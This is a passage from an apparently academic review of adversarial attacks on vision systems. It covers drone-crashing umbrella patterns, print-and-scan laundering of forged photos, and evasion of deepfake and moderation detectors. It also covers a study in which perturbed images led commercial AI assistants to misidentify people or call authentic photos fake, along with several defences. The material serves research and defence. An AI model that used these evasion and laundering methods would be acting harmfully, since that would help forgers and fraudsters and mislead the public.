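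Six successes in ten flights give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. The evidence that the effect exists is much stronger. On the DJI controller's screen, the tracking box jumped to a small part of the umbrella, and the drone then flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5 metres per second. A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the three drones in ten repeated tests, so covering the body does not explain the result.

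Only one umbrella worked on these drones. Its pattern came from MixFormer without the progressive method and looks roughly like a standing person. This pattern had also transferred best in digital tests between known trackers, though with a frame score of only 18.2 per cent. The progressive patterns, which caused every crash in the tests with full access, transferred poorly. An attacker who wants to crash an unfamiliar drone therefore has to use a pattern made without the progressive method, and can rely on it only where the drone already flies close.

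The attacker also has to notice the drone, open the umbrella and aim it. The printed patterns worked in recordings from up to 20 m, about as far as current consumer drones can track, and some worked from 30 or 40 m. Police drones with strong zoom lenses can follow a target from much further away, and nobody has tested FlyTrap on those.

The team surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out whether the umbrella would attract attention. They showed the participants a video of a crowd in which one person holds an umbrella although it isn't raining. Of the 200, 116 did not notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but paid it little attention, and 19 paid it special attention. When asked directly, 158 said using an umbrella on a dry day was not abnormal.

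The participants then compared the adversarial umbrella with eight from shops. It tied for third most eye-catching, and ten people chose it as the most suspicious. Three thought someone might use it for something illegal. The results make it plausible that a passer-by would ignore the umbrella, but the survey did not cover how a drone's operator would react if the person they were following suddenly pointed an umbrella at the camera and crouched behind it to make the attack more likely to work.

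### Single frames and whole systems

Dela Cruz and colleagues argue in their survey that success in single frames is weak evidence that an attack defeats a surveillance system. A tracker may recover a person whom the detector briefly missed, and a thermal camera may reveal someone whose shirt fools an ordinary one. The survey adds no experiments, but its claim can be tested with simple arithmetic and the FlyTrap results.

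A pattern that hides its wearer in 90 per cent of frames may still fail against a system that raises an alarm at the first detection. If frames were independent, a camera recording 25 frames a second would miss the wearer for a full second only 7 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, however, so the pattern's failures come in runs and the real figure is higher, possibly much higher. Two patterns with the same 90 per cent success rate can also fail in different ways. One might expose the wearer in an isolated frame every so often, which an operator would hardly notice, while the other might expose the wearer for a full second at every turn of the body. The success rates that Chen and colleagues report for their infrared patch are averages over frames, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart.

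FlyTrap shows that single-frame scores can also understate the danger. The ordinary pattern for SiamRPN with AlexNet had a frame score of only 17.0 per cent, yet it pulled the hand-carried drone within 6 m from every starting distance. To score well, a pattern must produce very small boxes as well as moderately small ones, but a moderately small box is enough to make a drone fly closer. On the commercial drones, a pattern that transferred weakly between known trackers still caused crashes.

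So the survey is right that frame scores are a poor guide to the outcome, but discounting them by a fixed amount would be a mistake, because the error can go in either direction depending on what the system does with each frame. The longest unbroken run of missed frames would be more informative for an alarm, and the number of identity switches would be more informative for tracking a person through a crowd.

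### Printing and scanning a forged picture

A forger can also erase much of the forensic evidence in a manipulated picture by printing it and then scanning or photographing the print. Most of the faint traces that Verdoliva describes belong to the original pixel grid. The printer turns the pixels into patterns of ink dots, and the scanner measures the paper on a new grid, so the periodic pattern of the camera's colour filter and the grid of JPEG blocks largely disappear. The camera sensor's noise is mostly too weak to survive printing.

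Even a careful scan shifts the grid of 8 × 8 JPEG blocks. If a picture 3,000 pixels wide lies on the scanner at an angle of half a degree, one end of a row is 26 pixels higher than the other, so a row of blocks crosses more than three rows of the new grid. Printing and scanning also alter the mismatch in noise or compression that revealed the splice along the edge of a pasted object, just as they alter the rest of the picture, and they leave traces of one printer and one scanner across the whole scan.

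This kind of laundering needs no gradients or knowledge of the detector. It could also erase an adversarial perturbation of one or two brightness levels, but once the traces are gone, the forger may no longer need one. Stronger perturbations can survive. In an experiment by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, described by Bagley and colleagues, adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and rephotographed.

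Printing an image and then photographing or scanning the print leaves evidence such as ink dots, paper texture, reduced sharpness and a limited range of colours. An analyst who finds these in a file that supposedly came straight from a phone has good reason to doubt that account. The same signs are not suspicious in a scan of an old family photograph, and an analyst can't tell from them whether anyone altered the picture before printing it. The analyst can still check the content for shadows that point in different directions, impossible reflections and repeated objects, which remain visible on paper.

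The success rates of adversarial patches can't be used to estimate how often laundering works. Those experiments tested object detectors and trackers, which detect or follow people and shapes that a good print preserves, whereas a forensic detector relies on details that printing destroys. The original file is therefore much more useful to courts and newsrooms than a scan of it, and if the original is missing, they have reason to ask how the picture has been handled.

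## Tests of commercial systems and records of real attacks

Platforms and newsrooms buy finished products, which add hidden preprocessing, thresholds and extra checks to the model. Results on a research detector may therefore not carry over to a product, and outside testers often have access only to an upload form. Products also misclassify some fakes that nobody has altered to fool them. Testers have to measure these errors first, or they will count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

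### Plain failure on fakes in circulation

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia, a detection tool for journalists. Seven people labelled it by tracing items to their sources and looking for signs of AI. Chandra and colleagues added no perturbations of their own.

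They tested 22 commercial models from seven companies and 11 open-source detectors, three for each medium and two that combine sound and picture. The table shows the range of AUCs for the nine single-medium open-source detectors and the results of the best commercial model.

| Medium | Open-source AUC, earlier test sets | Open-source AUC, circulating media | Best commercial AUC | Accuracy (%) | Fakes caught (%) |
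|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78 | 77 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89 | 84 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82 | 71 |

Chandra and colleagues report that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by an average of 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, though the individual video results give an average of about 41 per cent. A fall of nearly half from a value close to 1 leaves a detector with almost no ability to tell real from fake. The AUC of Ojha's image detector fell from 0.94 to 0.56 without any attack. RAID's perturbations later defeated the same detector.

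The commercial models did much better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy, the level that Chandra and colleagues expect of trained analysts. When the best image model flagged a picture as fake, it was right 99 per cent of the time, but it missed 29 per cent of the fakes.

These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The audio results may be too optimistic, because the labellers partly relied on commercial detectors when they couldn't trace a recording. The companies had not seen the test data, and the study used the versions available in December 2024. Chandra and colleagues' contracts barred them from naming the models in the results, so a newsroom can't use the study to choose a product.

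Much of the failure came from unfamiliar material. Two of the open-source video detectors were 21.3 per cent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models. Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60 per cent of the collection and tested them on the rest. The AUC of the best video detector rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and that of the best audio detector from 0.58 to 0.92. The image detectors improved little, perhaps because there were too few images to learn from.

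Some detector errors are hard to classify as either ordinary failures or attacks. Background music lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by 17.9 per cent and made them miss many more fakes. People who make deepfakes often add music, either to set a mood or to hide traces of synthesis, and an analyst can't tell which from the finished file.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites other tests with similar results, including audits of commercial tools on real political deepfakes and blinded tests of public detection platforms. These tests also used existing fakes, so they don't show how much worse the products would do on files that a forger had altered to evade detection.

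### Moderation services and AI assistants under attack

Researchers have attacked commercial image-moderation services since at least 2019. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports that adding random noise, which requires no knowledge of adversarial attacks, was enough to get pornographic images past the services of three large American companies. In one experiment with more elaborate changes, 54 per cent of the altered images got past the weakest service.

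Social media users now also ask AI assistants whether pictures are real. The assistants run on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested six commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They had no access to the models' parameters, so they computed perturbations on public CLIP encoders and submitted the altered images. They used an old technique to find out how much an unsophisticated attacker could do.

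Hundreds of attacks tried to make models mistake one person for another or to get sexual images past their filters. The success rate ranged from 22 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the task. These rates can't be applied to fact-checking, for which Zhang and colleagues give examples. In one, when asked about a photograph of a news event, an assistant answered that the picture looked altered or synthetic. Someone who wanted to discredit an authentic photograph could post a perturbed copy and let other users ask the assistant about it.

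Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the model follows its rules correctly but misperceives the picture. An attacker who can't choose the question has fewer options, though. Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker who posts a headline about a dead billionaire and wants Grok to name Elon Musk. When asked who had died, Grok rejected the story because it found no other report of it. When asked only who was in the picture, it answered "Elon Musk", which would leave readers of the headline to conclude falsely that he had died.

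Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as a lower bound, because a real attacker could test several versions of an image on a private account and post the one that works. This is plausible for a single image, but less so for an attacker who needs thousands to pass.

### Why published attacks failed on production cars

The best comparison between research models and products comes from cars. Many new cars have a camera that reads traffic signs and shows them to the driver. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such results hold for other cars.

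The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and tried to make them miss a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They rebuilt three published attacks that had worked on unfamiliar research models, and computed each attack on two surrogate models. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car. They did three drives for each combination.

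Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked. The other two, both against the stop sign and tested on the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the attacks' original papers. Success on research models also did not reliably predict which attacks would work. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, although its developers had reported success on a commercial vehicle. One of the two attacks that worked had a published rate of 18.9 per cent.

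Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in the way the cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. In such a car, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to prevent every single detection as the car approaches. If an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of ten independent moments, the chance that the car never registers the sign is only

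$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The car's memory helps an attacker who uses a false sign, because the sign only has to fool the car once. If it has a 10 per cent chance of doing so at each moment, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 65 per cent. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to earlier attacks, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a published range of roughly 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

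Memory can't explain the whole result, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign and the car that was fooled twice did have it. The unfamiliar models inside the cars probably explain much of the rest. Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 mph for safety, so a car starting 50 m away had about 22 seconds to read the sign. At 25 mph it would have had less than five, so attacks might be easier in real traffic. Three failed runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63 per cent.

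MeVer scores a video by its most suspicious shot, which has the same effect as the cars' memory. A forgery becomes harder to hide, and a false alarm becomes easier to cause. The umbrella attack on commercial drones shows that products can also be easy targets, and that an attack with a weak frame score can still cause a serious failure. An attack may therefore be more or less dangerous to a product than it was in research, so each product needs its own test.

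### Tests by companies that sell protection

Some published attacks come from companies that sell detection. According to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google's biometric account protection*, an employee of one such company, Reality Defender, used commercial face-swapping software to register synthetic faces with Google's new selfie-video check, and succeeded in both attempts. This shows that the attack is possible, but two successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 22 per cent.

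Reality Defender noted that the test covered one computer setup, one browser and its own Google account, and that nobody took over an account. It also concluded that such checks need deepfake detection. It sells that product, so it would have had little reason to publish a failed attempt. The test used no adversarial perturbation, so it doesn't show how well Google's check would withstand one.

Sumsub, which sells identity checks, has the same conflict of interest. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites Sumsub's benchmark as finding that simple changes in quality defeat most open-source detectors. The result is more credible because Carlini and Farid found something similar when they resized and recompressed fakes.

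### Altered advertisements on Chinese social media

The clearest record of people evading image filters comes from sexual advertising. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) downloaded about 4.04 million images from two Chinese platforms, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, to look for pornographic advertisements altered to get past automatic filters.

An advertisement has to tell customers where to go, so their software first kept only images with text or a QR code. It then looked for people and examined each one separately, which reduced the influence of disguises elsewhere in the image. Finally, it ran the images it judged pornographic through four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector missed. In tests, 91 per cent of the software's flags were correct, and it found 85 per cent of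 the images it should have flagged.

The search turned up more than 4,000 confirmed advertisements, or about one in a thousand of the images downloaded. Their makers had added noise or texture, blurred parts of the picture or removed its colour. Some had used animations, and one image looked different on a white background than on a black one. Most of these changes were easy to see. Yuan and colleagues contrast them with the nearly invisible noise of laboratory attacks, noting that the advertisers only needed the picture to stay attractive.

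Although the methods were crude, 35.6 per cent of the advertisements passed all four detectors. The collection left out every image that all four detectors caught, as well as advertisements that the platforms had already removed, so this figure isn't the success rate of altered images in general. The study does not establish which filters the platforms were running, so an image's presence on a forum doesn't prove that it had defeated the forum's filter.

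The advertising was organised. More than 3,500 accounts had posted the images, 1,676 of them hijacked from legitimate users. One campaign used 1,325 images to promote at least seven sexual apps. With this much at stake, the advertisers could have downloaded Yahoo's public detector and computed perturbations against it, but Yuan and colleagues describe no sign that they did.

### The dispute over gradients

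Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that research on adversarial machine learning largely overlooks what attacks and defences cost. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing websites, a deep-learning system in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, which it passed to human experts. The vast majority differed from anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. They published screenshots of 100 such pages.

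Their argument about cost also draws on a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past an unknown detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count the queries an attack needs, but a criminal may care more about the hours of work. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the study identified at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

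An attacker also has to defeat more than a neural network. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Only a few events reach the deep-learning layer, and the response is not immediate, so an attacker can't easily tell which layer caused a rejection.

This evidence may miss successful attacks. If a perturbation moves a page well across the decision boundary, the classifier confidently labels the page "harmless", so it doesn't go to the experts who review uncertain cases. The sample of 9,000 therefore contains near misses and leaves out the most successful attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their slides, where they answer their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

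Later papers that repeat the claim don't always add evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, states that there is no concrete case of an intruder using gradients, but cites Apruzzese as the source.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that, besides using simple tricks or gradients, an attacker could make random changes, test them and keep the best. This is still a deliberate search for the model's weaknesses, although it takes more attempts than following the gradient.

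There is strong evidence that most attackers use simple tricks. IT Brew's *What Hany Farid knows about defending against deepfakes* quotes Farid, Carlini's co-author, as saying that the average maker of deepfakes uses off-the-shelf tools, which makes the results easier to detect. (Farid co-founded a detection company, so he has an interest in the matter.) But this evidence can't rule out that some attackers use gradients. The difference in effort could also shrink, since Zhang and colleagues needed only public encoders and a technique that is about ten years old. If someone packaged their method as an app, computing a perturbation would take no more skill than applying a blur.

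### How deepfake frauds came to light

Frauds in live calls are better documented than attacks that evade filters, because the victims notice missing money. In May 2026, researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto noted that automated forensics played no part in the outcome of several well-known cases. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* summarises three of these cases.

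In 2019, criminals used a clone of a chief executive's voice to get a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. A follow-up call made the victim suspicious. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25.5 million during a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues, and the company discovered the fraud weeks later when it reconciled its accounts. An attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive failed because the recipient asked a question that only the real executive could answer.

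*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), the revised version of the research, adds a case from Tokyo. A job applicant, apparently using a deepfake, asked for fully remote work and ended the interview after learning that the job required in-person attendance. The company later found that the applicant's CV matched a real executive. After the interview, outside analysts noticed a faulty hairline and poor lip synchronisation in the recording.

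These cases are good evidence that a simple question or a call to a known number can stop a convincing fake. They also show that people often notice the fraud too late, as in the British and Arup cases, where the money had already gone. The accounts mention no detector running during the calls, so the cases are not evidence that forensic detectors fail against such fraud. They are also not evidence about adversarial perturbations, which a fraudster doesn't need if nobody is using a detector.

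The sample is also small and one-sided, because fake callers that a detector blocks are logged but don't make the news. Ho and colleagues say that the Tokyo case doesn't show how often such things happen. They propose adding checks on the conversation to forensics, and still consider detectors important for content moderation and forensic analysis. Conversation checks, such as asking a personal question, don't work on a photograph, so a news editor has to rely on its source, context and pixels.

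Even a good detector would be hard to run on every call. Ho and colleagues consider a hypothetical company with 100,000 calls, of which 100 are attacks. A defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of genuine calls would stop 90 attacks but interrupt 999 genuine calls, or about eleven false alarms for every attack stopped. If companies switch detectors off for this reason, records of real attacks will contain few cases in which a detector made a difference.

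### Which attacks leave a record

Each of these records is more likely to include a particular kind of attack. Sexual advertisements have to attract customers, so researchers can find them too. Clumsy phishing pages end up in a review queue, and large frauds appear in the accounts. Researchers publish their own attacks, which can then be included in lists of real cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue run by the American research organisation MITRE, and found that academics without malicious intent had carried out some of them.

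A forged photograph with an invisible perturbation has none of these features. If it passes the detector and people believe it, nobody has a reason to examine it. If someone later exposes it, they will probably do so by finding the original picture or a witness, and may never check the file for a perturbation.

How much an absence of cases proves depends on how likely each attack is to leave a record. Suppose that $N$ attacks take place and each has an independent chance $q$ of entering the record. The chance that the record stays empty is

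$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

If one attack in ten leaves a record, finding no records makes it unlikely that there have been more than about 30 attacks, because the chance that none of them left a record would be under 5 per cent. If only one in a thousand does, there could be about 3,000 attacks before that chance fell to 5 per cent. The absence of reported cases is therefore decent evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks, but very weak evidence against rare, careful ones. A court or newsroom dealing with one important picture has more reason to worry about the rare, careful attacks.

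Platforms could narrow the uncertainty by keeping a sample of original uploads and running them through detectors built years later on different encoders. If the old detector confidently passed a file and the new one rejects it, the file would be worth examining for perturbations, although many such files would be ordinary fakes from generators the old detector was not trained on.

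## Trials of defences for forensic detectors

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training exposes a detector to attacks while it learns. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the developer looks for the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of raising the loss, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images with their correct labels. The program attacks a batch with a few steps of PGD, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats this on the next batch with the new parameters. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

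A developer can avoid most of that work by computing the adversarial images once, before training, and adding them to the training set. But the detector then learns to withstand attacks on an earlier model, and it may face different ones.

### The DUMB benchmark

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, published in January 2026 by researchers at the company Thales, tests the cheaper method. The name comes from the ways in which attacker and defender may differ: dataset source, model architecture and the balance of classes. (The benchmark keeps the last of these fixed.)

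The researchers trained five detectors on FaceForensics++, which contains four kinds of face forgery. The detectors were Xception; UCF, which detects traces that different forgery methods share; RECCE, which learns to reconstruct faces as well as classify them; SPSL, which analyses the phase of an image's frequencies; and SRM, which analyses an image's noise residue. The researchers attacked them with FGSM, four-step PGD, and FPBA, which targets both pixels and frequencies. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 9/255. They ran the tests on held-out videos from FaceForensics++ and faces from Celeb-DF, a dataset made with a different face-swapping method.

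Against undefended detectors, PGD succeeded in 99.6 per cent of cases with full access and 89.8 per cent when the surrogate had a different architecture. On Celeb-DF, the rates were 65.1 per cent when the surrogate had the same architecture and 66.7 per cent when it had a different one. The other two attacks were weaker throughout.

The researchers then retrained every detector separately on each of eleven training sets, in which a fifth of the images were adversarial. Seven sets used one, two or all three attacks, computed on the detector's own architecture. Three used a single attack computed on several architectures, and the last combined all the attacks and architectures. The table shows the success rate in per cent for the main strategies, averaged over detectors and attacks.

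| Training | Same model, FaceForensics++ | Other model, FaceForensics++ | Same model, Celeb-DF | Other model, Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1 | 14.4 | 55.7 | 54.1 |
| FPBA, several surrogates | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| All three attacks | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
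| All attacks, several surrogates | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

On data similar to the training set, training on PGD examples from several surrogate models cut the success rate of attacks transferred between models from 68.7 to 14.4 per cent. On Celeb-DF, the same training had almost no effect, and training on FGSM examples raised the success rate by about ten percentage points.

Adversarial training protected detectors mainly against the attacks used in training. After PGD training, PGD succeeded in about 0.1 per cent of cases with the same architecture, but FGSM and FPBA still succeeded in about 30 per cent. When the researchers trained on two attacks and tested on the third, the third succeeded in 30 to 36 per cent of cases on familiar data with the same architecture, and in 57 to 73 per cent on Celeb-DF with a different architecture.

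The Celeb-DF columns should be read with some caution. The success rate counts every attacked image that the detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. The undefended detectors had an average AUC of only 0.80 on this dataset, so part of the 55.8 per cent is ordinary error. Both surrogate and target were trained on FaceForensics++, so these columns test the attack on unfamiliar faces but do not test an attacker who trained on different data. According to the benchmark's description, the surrogate and the undefended target in the "same model" column are the same trained network. PGD should then have succeeded nearly every time, but it succeeded only 65.1 per cent of the time, and the paper does not explain why.

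The benchmark also reports a mitigation rate:

$$\frac{\text{success before training} - \text{success after training}}{\text{success before training}}$$

The reported mitigation rate can contradict the attack success rates in the table. After PGD training, the success rate of attacks with the same architecture on Celeb-DF rose from 53.0 to 58.4 per cent, yet the reported mitigation rate is +10.3 per cent. After FPBA training, the success rate fell to 47.5 per cent, yet the mitigation rate is −4.4 per cent. The paper does not give its method for averaging the mitigation rate, and the averages in its table do not reproduce the reported values.

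Averaging separate ratios could cause such reversals. Suppose training cuts an attack's success rate against one detector from 20 to 2 per cent but raises it against another from 60 to 90 per cent. The average success rate rises from 40 to 46 per cent, yet the mitigation rates, +90 and −50 per cent, average +20 per cent. The raw success rates are therefore the safer guide.

The defence had little effect on detection performance on unattacked images. The AUC on FaceForensics++ was between 0.943 and 0.955, compared with 0.954 without the defence, and the AUC on Celeb-DF rose slightly. The benchmark does not include a false-alarm rate for real images, so it is unknown whether the defence would lead to more false accusations.

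A bigger gap is that none of the attacks was adaptive. The researchers computed every test image on the original, undefended detectors. Even in the "same model" columns, therefore, the attacker has a copy of the detector from before its defensive training and doesn't know that it has changed. The 1.1 per cent in the table is little guide to how well an attacker would do by computing gradients on the defended detector.

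### Attacks that take the defence into account

Chuan Guo and co-workers defended ordinary image classifiers by changing each picture before classifying it, for example by cropping it at random, compressing it or rebuilding it from small pieces of other images. According to Fatima and colleagues, this blocked about 60 per cent of strong attacks by someone who knew the model and about 90 per cent of strong black-box attacks.

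In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked this defence with full knowledge of how it worked. Earlier attacks had failed because compression and rebuilding give no useful gradient. They ran the real transformation when computing the classifier's output, but computed the gradient as if the transformation left the picture unchanged. They also averaged over the defence's random choices. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

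Fatima and colleagues use similar randomness in their own detector. It makes several copies of each picture, with slight changes in size, brightness or the position of the JPEG grid, and averages their scores. An attacker who knows this could average over such copies too, using expectation over transformation.

Their main defence is attack-aware training, which replaces the perturbation budget with a list of ordinary edits, such as recompression, resampling and regraining. For each training picture, the program draws $K$ edits and keeps the most damaging:

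$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in \mathcal{K}} L(\theta, t(x), y)$$

If recompression gives a loss of 0.2, resampling 0.5 and regraining 1.4, the detector learns from the regrained copy, which has the highest loss. Training again minimises the maximum loss, but the program finds that maximum by trying a few options.

Fatima and colleagues report that the detector separated real from fake almost perfectly under these edits, with regraining the hardest. They also report low calibration error, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly match how often the detector is right, which should help analysts avoid treating a doubtful score as an accusation. The results are encouraging for defence against ordinary editing, but they do not show how the detector would respond to a perturbation computed from its gradients.

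### Keeping the choice of features secret

Mauro Barni and co-workers proposed hiding part of the detector from the attacker. The analyst starts with a large set of forensic features, picks some at random, trains the detector on those and keeps the selection secret. An attacker may know the full set and the procedure, but has to guess which features the detector uses.

A simplified example shows how much a secret choice of features can help a detector. Suppose a fake's score is the sum of 100 features that contribute 0.1 each, and a positive total means "fake". The attacker lowers ten features by slightly more than 1 each, just enough to make the full total negative. A detector that uses 50 features chosen at random still catches the fake if they include fewer than five of the ten altered features, which happens 37 per cent of the time. If the attacker lowers each of the ten by 2 instead,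 the detector catches the fake only if it uses fewer than three of them, which happens less than 5 per cent of the time.

In this model the attacker can recover most of the lost success by changing the image more. An adaptive attacker would train many detectors with different random draws and fool them all at once, much as Eddoubi and colleagues did with their seven detectors. The defence may also make the detector less accurate when nobody attacks, because discarding half the features may discard useful evidence.

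### Combining detectors and kinds of evidence

Several detectors together are harder to fool than one, but depending on how their results are combined, they can also wrongly flag more real images. If two detectors each flag 5 per cent of real images independently, a newsroom that treats a picture as fake when either detector flags it will wrongly flag 9.75 per cent of real images.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, report a much worse result. They entered the ImageCLEF 2026 competition with two detectors, one for wholly generated images and one for manipulated faces. Together, the detectors identified 99.4 per cent of the organisers' deepfakes and 88.2 per cent of those from other participants. But they correctly classified only 43 and 57 per cent of the images in the two real sets, and flagged the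 rest as fake.

Much of the trouble came from an extra rule, which called an image fake if both detectors gave it a probability above 4 per cent. Kim and colleagues chose this limit using 5,000 fakes and 2,000 real images. The rule caught 825 more fakes and wrongly flagged 392 more real images, an apparent net gain of 433. But those were 16.5 per cent of the fakes and 19.6 per cent of the real images. Anyone who tunes a detector on a collection that is mostly fakes can make the same mistake of comparing counts instead of rates.

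A single detector can also draw on different kinds of evidence. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, a June 2026 study by Abu Taib Mohammed Shahjahan and co-workers, adds three kinds to an existing detector, D³. One part of the system processes the original picture, another processes it cut into shuffled patches, and a third processes only the estimated noise. A further module summarises the resulting features by their mean, variance, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). The upsampling inside many generators leaves sharp spikes in an image's frequencies, and the researchers expected kurtosis to detect these even after an attack had made the mean and variance look natural.

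The attack in the main tests adjusts a generator's parameters, without adding noise to the images, until a surrogate detector classifies its fakes as real. On one set of such fakes, the published D³ was 81.9 per cent accurate and the new version 97.15 per cent. The comparison favours the new version, because its training data included ordinary images from the same family of generators, while the published model was not retrained. But a variant of the new detector that used only the mean reached 85.3 per cent, so the added statistics probably help.

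Shahjahan and co-workers also modified five weaker detectors. The best result was for a detector based on frequency coefficients. Under the strongest attack, its recall dropped by 88.35 percentage points before the modification and by 9.8 points after it. Another modified detector, Patch-Forensics, still lost 58.6 points.

They tested an adaptive attack only in a preliminary experiment. It steered the kurtosis of the fakes towards that of real images, and the improved frequency detector lost about 30 per cent of its recall. They excluded attacks that add noise from their main evaluation because the images in RAID were visibly degraded. However, RAID's perturbations are large, and an attacker may need far smaller ones.

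In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) later retrained the design on AI-generated video and attacked it with full access to the model. On a general video benchmark, the retrained detector caught every fake before the attack but none after changes of at most two brightness levels. On real footage of politicians, one-level changes made it flag 91 per cent of clips as fake. The original was built for still images and an attacker without access to the model, so this test was harsher than its designers had planned for. However, the perfect detection before the attack shows that the retrained version had learned its task.

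### Filtering out the perturbation

*Purification* tries to remove a perturbation from an image before the image reaches the detector. It is poorly suited to forensic work, because a filter strong enough to erase a faint perturbation may also erase the traces of forgery, which are faint too. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, tried JPEG compression, resizing, added noise and median filtering before running a localisation model. These steps hardly helped against FGSM and helped only moderately against an attack that optimises a minimal perturbation.

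Kim and colleagues use the filter as an alarm instead. They run the detector twice, on the original picture and on a copy passed through a 3 × 3 median filter, and measure

$$\big|f(T(x)) - f(x)\big|$$

where $f$ is the detector's logit and $T$ the filter. A perturbation tuned to exact pixel values should lose its effect after filtering, so the score of an attacked image should jump.

Kim and colleagues tried this on six detectors that share the same CLIP encoder. It worked well only with Effort, which ForgeryEraser had fooled thoroughly. Effort separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.98 for their own attack and 0.81 to 0.89 for other sources. After JPEG compression at quality 80, the range fell to 0.58–0.79, and at quality 70 or below no useful signal remained. The alarm could therefore work on an original upload, but probably not on a copy a fact-checker downloaded from a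 social network.

Two earlier versions had looked better until Kim and colleagues tested them on the competition's 24,404 images. The first compared how eight detectors' scores changed when an image was cropped, and reached an AUC of 0.98 in a controlled test. On the full collection it gave false alarms for 87.2 per cent of images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, but only 6.7 per cent of those at 90 or above, so it was in effect detecting compression. The second measured how unusual an image's internal features were. It reached an AUC of 1.000 in a pilot with 100 images per category, but recognised none of the team's own 1,002 attacked images in the full collection.

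Kim and colleagues did not test the surviving method against an adaptive attack. They acknowledge that an image built against Effort could plausibly evade both the detector and the alarm, since the attacker would only need to keep the score low on both the image and its filtered copy.

### Restoring the map of a forged region

Peng and colleagues trained a network to cancel the perturbation instead of filtering it. Their module, $S$, computes a correction from the input image $x$ and adds it to the image, so the localisation model receives $x + S(x)$.

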